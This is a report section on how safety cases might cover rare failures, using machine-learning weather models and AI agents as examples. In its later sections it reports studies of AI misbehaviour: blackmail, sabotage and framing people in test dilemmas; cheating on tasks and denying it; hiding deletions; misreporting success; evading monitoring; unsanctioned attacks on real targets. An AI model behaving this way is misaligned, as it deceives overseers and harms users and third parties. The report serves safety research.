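Aircraft engineers faced a more severe form of this problem when computers began to control flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. At that rate, it would fail on average once in 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

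Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from Bayesian statistics. If nobody has any prior knowledge of a program's failure rate and it has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t = t₀ gives 50%, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. Engineers need strong evidence from outside the test to justify much more confidence than that.

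Weather forecasts don't need to be as reliable as flight controls. Because the weather is uncertain, a service might accept a serious failure on one major storm in 100, and 300 cases without such a failure could show that a model meets that standard. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected to readers who had taken fixed numerical limits from their earlier paper. They wrote that what testing can show depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect. Their arguments about shortcuts apply to weather models more directly than the aviation figures do.

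One shortcut is to repair each fault as it appears and predict future reliability from the improvement so far. This brings diminishing returns because common faults appear first. After 40 failures in one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures at that point. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the average. ECMWF found the false rain over the English Fens because it recurred day after day, but a fault that affects only one kind of hurricane could go undetected for decades.

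Another shortcut is to run several independently written programs and use the majority answer. If three programs each fail on one input in a million and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment with 27 versions of one program and a million test inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so versions written by different teams tend to fail on the same ones.

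The same reasoning applies to services that run machine-learning and physics-based models side by side. If each model missed 10% of major storms independently, they would both miss the same storm 1% of the time. But a service would need about 300 storms without a joint miss to show that the joint rate was below 1%, as many as it would need to show this for a single model.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can process them quickly. A program that makes one decision a month, and takes a tenth of a second to make it, could complete the required tests in 16 days. Weather models seem to fit this description, since GraphCast takes about a minute per forecast and could make 3,000 in about two days. However, a tester also has to know the right answer for every input, which for real storms means waiting for them to happen.

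Simulation removes the need to wait for rare conditions to occur. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, so the main worry had become whether the test set-up and its way of judging answers could be trusted. Strigini's *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025) adds that even expensive analyses that conclude accidents are sufficiently improbable often turn out to be wrong.

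### Extrapolating with extreme value theory

Extreme value theory estimates how often values beyond the record should occur. It rests on a mathematical result that the highest of many values, such as the hottest temperature each summer, tends to follow one family of distributions under fairly general conditions:

P(maximum ≤ z) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

Here μ sets the typical maximum, σ how much it varies, and ξ the shape of the tail. If ξ is negative, as it usually is for temperature, the distribution has an upper limit at μ − σ/ξ. With μ = 35 °C, σ = 2 °C and ξ = −0.2, the limit is 45 °C. With ξ = −0.3, it is just under 42 °C. A few decades of data are often not enough to distinguish between two such values of ξ.

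The method also assumes that future extremes come from the same distribution as past ones. *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (Risser, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, when temperatures rose well above the upper limits calculated with the theory from the region's climate records.

Extreme value theory describes how rare weather events are, not how well a model forecasts them. A researcher could fit the same kind of distribution to a model's forecast errors, but would have to assume that the largest errors follow the pattern of the smaller ones. That assumption would have failed for the FourCastNet versions trained without strong cyclones, because their errors were ordinary for weaker storms but severe for storms stronger than those in their training data.

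### 7,424 forecasts from each day

Machine-learning models are fast enough to replace some of this extrapolation with very large numbers of forecasts. Risser and colleagues made 7,424 forecasts from each day of June, July and August 2023, using 29 separately trained copies of a deterministic network and slightly altered starting states. They left the summer of 2023 out of the training data. They compared the temperatures forecast ten days ahead with those in the 50-member IFS ensemble and in ERA5.

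The IFS ensemble missed 5.8% of the observed heat extremes, meaning that they were hotter than any of its forecasts, while the huge ensemble missed only 0.6%. Much of this difference comes from size, because a larger ensemble naturally misses fewer extremes. If reality behaved like one more member of an ensemble with M members, it would be hotter than all of them with probability 1/(M + 1), which is 2% for the IFS ensemble's 50 members and 0.013% for the huge ensemble's 7,424. The IFS ensemble therefore missed about three times as many extremes as an ideal ensemble of its size would, and the huge ensemble about 45 times as many.

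Risser and colleagues also used extreme value theory to extrapolate from the 50 IFS forecasts to the temperature that only one forecast in 1,000 should exceed. On 30.6% of land, this temperature was higher in the huge ensemble than the extrapolation supported, typically by 1–3 °C. Part of this gap may come from differences between the models, whose average summer maxima differed in many places.

Comparing samples from the same machine-learning model avoids that problem. When Risser and colleagues extrapolated from 58 of its forecasts, the 95% uncertainty ranges contained the huge ensemble's value on only 91.7% of land, so they were slightly too narrow even though they averaged 2.7 °C wide. This is good evidence that a large sample describes a model's own extremes better than extrapolation from a small one.

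It is less certain whether the real atmosphere could have produced those extremes. The network receives no information about soil moisture, which affects how hot the air can get, and Risser and colleagues tested only one type of model. Most of the hottest forecasts describe weather that never happened, so there are no observations to check them against.

### Simulating rare events with physics

Lancelin and colleagues used a machine-learning model to guide physics-based simulations instead of replacing them. Simple sampling is very inefficient for rare events. A once-in-1,000-years heatwave would occur only 0.4 times on average in 400 simulated summers, and estimating its frequency to within about 10% would take around 100,000 summers.

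Each of the 400 runs of the climate model PlaSim starts with a statistical weight of 1/400. When the program copies a run that the network predicts will become very hot, it adjusts the weights. If it makes ten copies of one run, each copy has a weight of 1/4,000. If five of those copies and no other runs end in a record heatwave, the estimated probability is 5/4,000, or once in 800 years. Because the weights correct for the copying, biased forecasts from the network need not bias the estimated probability, as long as they still help to identify the runs likely to become very hot.

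For heatwaves expected about once in 10,000 years, extreme value theory applied to 400 ordinary runs gave an uncertainty range up to four times wider than this method did. But the method can mislead if it uses a poor rule for choosing which runs to copy. When Lancelin and colleagues used the traditional rule of copying runs that were already hot, the estimated strength of heatwaves levelled off for events rarer than about once in 100 years, falsely suggesting that heatwaves could get no stronger.

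Simulations of this kind could supply thousands of test cases with known outcomes. A tester would start the machine-learning model from a simulated state a few days before an extreme and compare its forecast with how the physics-based simulation continued. Lancelin and colleagues suggest using their simulated extremes to train and validate machine-learning models, but they did not examine how well PlaSim's rare events match reality. The test assumes that simulated extremes develop as real ones do, and PlaSim is much simpler than the models weather services use.

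An operational model trained on ERA5 would probably make errors in PlaSim's climate simply because that climate differs from the real one. Retraining the model on PlaSim would remove the mismatch, but the test would then assess the training method rather than the model in daily use. Messori and colleagues list training on simulations of warmer climates among the largely untested ways to improve forecasts of unprecedented weather.

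### Removing known extremes

Sun and colleagues retrained FourCastNet without the strongest storms, then tested it on them. This method doesn't need simulated outcomes because the withheld storms really happened. But it still tests a specially trained version, so the service has to assume that the operational model would fail or succeed in the same way on storms stronger than any in its own training data. The test also can't cover storms stronger than the strongest on record.

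Testing a model on withheld storms is better at exposing a weakness than at proving reliability. If the storms are independent and the model fails on all 20, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at least 86%. If it succeeds on all 20, its failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the same confidence level.

### Can an AI model supply its own test cases?

A test case needs a starting state and a correct outcome. A machine-learning model can help find starting states that might lead to extreme heat or an unusually strong hurricane. If the model also supplies the outcome, the test mainly measures whether two models agree.

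Agreement between two models is weak evidence of reliability when both learned from the same data. If developers had generated test storms with the FourCastNet versions trained without strong cyclones, even thousands of forecasts would probably have included almost no realistic Category 5 storms. Another model with the same weakness would have passed easily. Generating more forecasts would have made the test look more thorough without adding the missing storms.

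It is safer to use a machine-learning model to guide the search and a physics-based model to simulate the outcome. The search could still miss kinds of extremes that the guiding model fails to identify, so some test cases should come from random sampling or a search guided by a different model. A model that then passed 3,000 independent simulated storms would have a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in the simulated atmosphere. Applying that figure to the real atmosphere requires evidence that the simulated storms are realistic, and for the strongest hurricanes that evidence comes from the same few real storms each year.

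## What does the weather case imply for the safety assurance of superhuman AI?

An AI system can outperform people, or the best existing method, on average and still do worse in rare conditions. Machine-learning weather models have done this in a field where performance is unusually easy to check. They have also beaten physics-based models on record heat, so failure in rare conditions is not a general rule. Relying on a superhuman system, meaning one that outperforms people at its task, therefore requires separate evidence of how it performs in rare conditions.

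### What a safety case has to show

Safety assurance means establishing confidence that a system's risks are low enough and explaining the reasons for it to others. Its main tool is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers and healthcare organisations have since adopted them, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks.

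*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The right-hand column applies them to an invented safety case for a hurricane model.

| Part | What it has to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What counts as safe enough | The model misses fewer than 1 in 100 major hurricanes three days ahead, with no more false alarms than today's forecasts |
| Scope | Where the argument holds | This version of the model, for Atlantic storms no stronger than those on record |
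| Evidence | What supports the claim | Results on storms that the developers kept out of training |
| Argument | Why the evidence is enough | Reasons to expect similar results on future storms |

The objective of safety assurance has to concern outcomes, and a system does not meet it just by passing state-of-the-art tests or outranking another system. WeatherNext 2 beat the IFS ensemble on record heat, but a health service still needs to know whether either forecast is good enough to plan for a deadly heatwave.

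### From average superiority to safety

Suppose a hospital is considering an AI agent to check prescriptions in place of its pharmacists, and 100 of every 100,000 prescriptions contain a rare and dangerous combination of drugs (these numbers are invented).

| | Pharmacists | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 99,900 ordinary prescriptions | 999 | 500 |
| Dangerous combinations missed, out of 100 | 10 | 20 |
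| All errors | 1,009 | 520 |

The agent makes about half as many errors but misses twice as many dangerous combinations. It is the safer choice only if a missed combination does less harm than about 50 ordinary errors. To conclude that a system is safe because it is better on average, we must therefore also assume that its advantage holds in the cases where errors do the most harm.

Weather research has several counterexamples to that premise, and one is enough to refute it as a general rule. The FourCastNet networks trained without strong cyclones matched the others on average scores but failed on Category 5 storms. Researchers created that weakness on purpose, but ordinary models have similar ones. AIFS had lower errors than the IFS on most variables, but the tropical cyclones it forecast were far too weak.

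The premise held for record heat. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 beat the raw IFS ensemble by about as much on record heat as on temperatures overall. Its lead was also about as large above the 90th percentile, where its Brier score was 23% better. Wessel and colleagues conclude that any trouble the models have with extrapolation does not currently make their forecasts of record heat worse than the physics-based ensemble's. They leave open whether the models can forecast tropical cyclones and extreme rain beyond the historical record. Results for record wind were mixed, and nobody could have predicted this difference between heat and wind from the average scores alone.

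Some reported failures in rare conditions depended on the scoring. Biegert and colleagues stress that a model's performance varies with the data, the task and the measure. In their October study, HRES came first or, at longer lead times, last, depending on how the score treated false alarms. In June, they had tested a version of GraphCast that starts from ECMWF's operational analysis. After recalibration, it generally beat HRES on monthly records, so GraphCast's good results did not depend on starting from ERA5.

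The weather studies do not discuss AI safeguards, but safety researchers could make the same mistake when testing them. For example, a filter meant to stop requests for help with cyberattacks could get a perfect score by blocking everything if it were tested only on real attack requests, or by blocking nothing if testers counted only wrongly blocked requests.

### How far the analogy goes

Weather models differ from general AI agents in ways that affect how well people can test each. The judgements in the last column are inferences, not findings of any study.

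| | Weather models | General AI agents | Assurance of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Arrives within days | Often unknown or expensive to establish | Harder |
| Past cases | Decades of records | A few years of incomplete reports | Harder |
| Second opinion | Physics-based models | People and other AI models | Harder |
| Effect of the output | Does not change the weather | Changes the situation the agent faces next | Harder |
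| Reaction to a test | None | May recognise the test and behave differently | Harder |
| New test cases | Must occur or come from a simulation | Testers can write and repeat them | Easier |
| Unfamiliar cases | The model still issues a forecast | The agent can stop or ask a person | Easier |

Even in weather research the correct answer is uncertain, since ERA5 and HRES-fc0 often disagree about which records fell. With AI agents, testers may not find out that a failure happened at all. The US standards agency NIST searched the transcripts of agent tests for cheating and warned that its figures are detections by its current tool, which may miss cases. If a tool finds a share s of all cheating and never accuses an honest agent,

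true rate = detected rate / s

A detected cheating rate of 2% means a true rate of 2.5% if the detection tool finds 80% of the cheating, but 10% if it finds only 20%. Asking the agent whether it cheated is a poor substitute for detection. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

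The record of past failures is also thin. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something. The list shows what can go wrong but not how often, because nobody knows how many tasks agents carried out without incident.

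*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of the sessions and made severe attempts to evade monitoring in a similar share. That sample is large enough to estimate the rates of common faults, but not the rate of a failure that happens once in a million sessions.

Testing an AI agent can cause real harm, unlike rerunning a forecast of an old hurricane. In recent incidents, AI systems told only to complete a cybersecurity test attacked real outside targets. AISI therefore used language models to simulate the whole environment for *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had turned off the classifiers that normally block such activity,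 so the result describes what the model attempts, not how often it would succeed in ordinary use. It still shows that a newer model can be worse on a rare but serious behaviour.

Agents are easier to test than weather models. A weather service would have to wait decades for 300 Category 5 storms, but the hospital's pharmacists could write 300 prescriptions with dangerous drug combinations in a few days and give each to the agent many times. However, these tests would cover only dangers the pharmacists had thought of. Unlike a weather model, an agent can also look up an unfamiliar drug or refer the prescription to a person, so FourCastNet's failure to extrapolate is weak evidence about how a general agent would handle a new situation.

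The lesson about average scores applies most strongly to superhuman AI. If a good average does not guarantee good forecasts of rare storms, where the outcome is known within days, it does not guarantee safety where the outcome may stay hidden. The lesson about scoring also applies, because it follows from arithmetic and does not depend on the atmosphere. The good results on record heat apply least, because they rest on hundreds of thousands of cases with known outcomes, and few uses of general agents offer comparable evidence.

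### Predicting rare behaviour from a small test

A developer may test a language model on a few thousand prompts, while users send deployed models billions of queries a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use a small test to predict the results of a much larger one. For each prompt, they estimated the probability that the model would produce a particular harmful output. These estimates are informative even when the output never appears in the test, because a prompt that doesn't produce it on one attempt might still produce it once in 10,000 attempts.

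Let p(n) be the probability for the most dangerous prompt that a tester should expect among n prompts. Drawing on extreme value theory, Jones and colleagues assumed that

−log p(n) = C n^(−α)

where C and α are constants. They fitted these to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. In an invented example, the tester has 1,000 prompts and extrapolates the last two rows:

| Number of prompts | Probability for the most dangerous prompt | Source |
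|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Extrapolation |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Extrapolation |

Each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the logarithm by the same factor, which is two thirds in this example. A model that looks almost perfectly safe in the test would receive a prompt that succeeds once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues used the tail of the results from 900 prompts to predict the result for 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also tried extrapolating from typical behaviour by fitting a curve to all the test prompts. Across their tests, this second method underestimated the most dangerous prompt 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the tail.

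The gap between the two methods was much wider when they predicted what share of prompts would regularly produce dangerous information. The tail method was typically wrong by a factor of about six or seven, and the other method by a factor of thousands. This is direct evidence from language models that typical behaviour is a poor guide to rare behaviour. It also shows that a modest test can reveal a good deal about rare behaviour if the tester measures probabilities instead of counting failures.

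Small probabilities matter in total as well. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 63%

A developer could find no dangerous prompt and still face a probable failure.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, used Claude models that are now old, and drew the test prompts and later prompts from the same source. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model and that users may find new uses for it. Their method predicts how a model will respond to more prompts of a familiar kind. This is closer to forecasting a local weather record than a gray swan, though that comparison is this report's inference.

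### Training on cases that resemble the test

Developers can improve a test result without making a model much safer in general. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's Claude models could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something like this in 22% of cases.

The team first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, but this lowered the rate only to 15%. Training on answers that also explained the ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of such answers lowered it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

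Quite different training, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, produced a similar test result. It used about 3 million tokens (pieces of text), compared with 85 million for the largest set of training cases that resembled the test, and the model also did better on a separate audit. The test result was better evidence in this experiment because the training did not resemble the test.

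The results for released models support the same conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never resorted to blackmail in it. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame a gap in the original safety training. It consisted mostly of conversations, which was enough while people used the models for chat, but it hardly covered acting through software tools, which the models later began to do. FourCastNet's failure on strong cyclones also came from a gap in its training data. However, a network trained without violent storms lacks knowledge of them, while Claude could recognise blackmail and still commit it.

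A language model's behavior in a test can also depend on how the test is presented, whereas renaming a storm would not change GraphCast's forecast. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the test's story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was continuing a piece of fiction. They ran their experiments on models whose initial training ended before the test was published, so that the models could not have learned about it beforehand.

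### What a cheating rate measures

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The company keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate that *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports is 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent tasked with freeing up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

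These figures are averages over 25 scenarios. A model with a rate of 0.8% could cheat in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, the model would be safe for most work but unsafe for one kind, so a buyer needs the results for each scenario.

Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times, which improves the estimate for that scenario but provides little evidence about new ones. If the 25 scenarios were a random sample of all possible tasks and a model cheated in none of them, the 95% upper bound on the share of tasks that lead to cheating would still be 11%. The tracker provides good evidence of large differences between models, but it can't show that the best of them would cheat only once in 10,000 tasks.

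Cheating rates also change when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated too, including kinds of agent that rarely cheated alone. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

In networks of 256 agents, Vaid found that 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If a test of single agents had measured that 2% rate, the chance that at least one of 256 agents working independently would cheat is 1 − 0.98^256, or about 99.4%, and the others could then copy it. So if the hospital planned to use a team of agents, testing them singly would greatly underestimate how often they would cheat. Weather forecasts can share errors, but a bad forecast for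 one city doesn't make the next city's forecast worse.

### What a safety case should contain

The evidence from both fields suggests some requirements for a safety case. These requirements are inferences, and none of the studies sets them out in this form.

Before testing, the hospital should decide how many dangerous combinations the agent may miss and how many safe prescriptions it may block. If the hospital set these limits afterwards, it could choose ones that favour the system it already preferred. It should also test the pharmacists on the same cases. Their results show the level of performance the agent would replace, but matching it may not be enough, because missing 10 out of 100 dangerous combinations may be too many for either.

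Results on rare cases should include the number of independent cases tested. If the agent misses nothing in 300 independent test prescriptions, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 1%. If all 300 are variations on ten drug combinations, and the agent handles every variation of a combination the same way, the bound is about 26%.

Developers should say which tests resemble their training data, and an outside body should keep further tests that developers never see. A record of the training data would help that body choose its tests. Anyone who knew that FourCastNet's training data contained no strong tropical cyclones would have known to test the model on them. Similarly, anyone who knew that Claude's safety training consisted almost entirely of chat would have had reason to test it on tasks with software tools.

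Testers also need to measure how well their reviewers detect failures. They can plant known cases of cheating among the transcripts and count how many the reviewers find. If the reviewers find 45 of 50, the testers can assume in the safety case that reviewers catch about 90% of cheating of that kind. Cheating that agents have deliberately hidden may be harder to find, so some of the planted cases should be hidden too.

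The test should cover the whole system as people will use it. Wessel and colleagues make this point about weather forecasts, because statistical corrections and human judgement come between the raw model and the public. For the hospital, the system includes the software that supplies patient records, any other agents and the staff who respond to alerts. Even an agent that finds every dangerous combination won't protect patients if the staff have learned to ignore its warnings.

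Finally, the safety case has to state what would make it invalid. A new drug, a new records system or a new version of the model could invalidate it, just as ECMWF's improved analyses made GraphCast's forecasts worse. Feakins and colleagues argue that a safety case should accompany a system from the start of development until people stop using it. They criticise much of the work on AI safety cases for concentrating on the decision to release a model.

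### Objections

Demanding this much evidence could keep a better system out of use. In the hospital example, every 100,000 prescriptions checked without the agent lead to about 500 avoidable errors. Rather than replace its pharmacists or reject the agent, the hospital could have both check every prescription. If their misses are independent, only 2 of the 100 dangerous combinations get past both. If the agent also misses every combination that the pharmacists miss, 10 get past, as many as today. Weather services made a similar choice when they ran AIFS alongside the IFS. The arrangement fails if the pharmacists check less carefully because they trust the agent, so the hospital would also have to measure whether their checking gets worse.

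Another objection is that safety cases encourage people to defend a conclusion instead of looking for problems. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that they harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues accept that a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. To avoid this, they propose basing it on the risks that developers identify and reduce throughout the project. The requirements above would help only if someone outside the company could reject the case and the developers had to include unfavourable results.

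Feakins and colleagues also object to relying mainly on tests. They write that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that tests such as those for bird strikes are only one part of the safety argument. This is a strong objection to any safety case that rests on a benchmark score. But developers can't yet calculate a neural network's behaviour from its design, the way engineers can calculate the load on a turbine blade. They can find out by experiment which development decisions matter. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote its training answers to fit Anthropic's principles, the rate of misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. Such experiments support a claim about why a model behaves well, but only in the situations that the researchers test.

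The failure rate that people can accept depends on how much harm a failure does. Some failures are too rare to measure, so a superhuman system with unlimited freedom to act could never meet these demands, but one with limited authority could. If the agent can only add warnings for the pharmacists, a missed combination leaves the patient with the same human check as before. If it can approve prescriptions by itself, the hospital needs much stronger evidence. The hospital could start by letting the agent only add warnings and give it more authority as evidence accumulates, but years without an accident in the limited role would not show that the agent is safe in the wider one.
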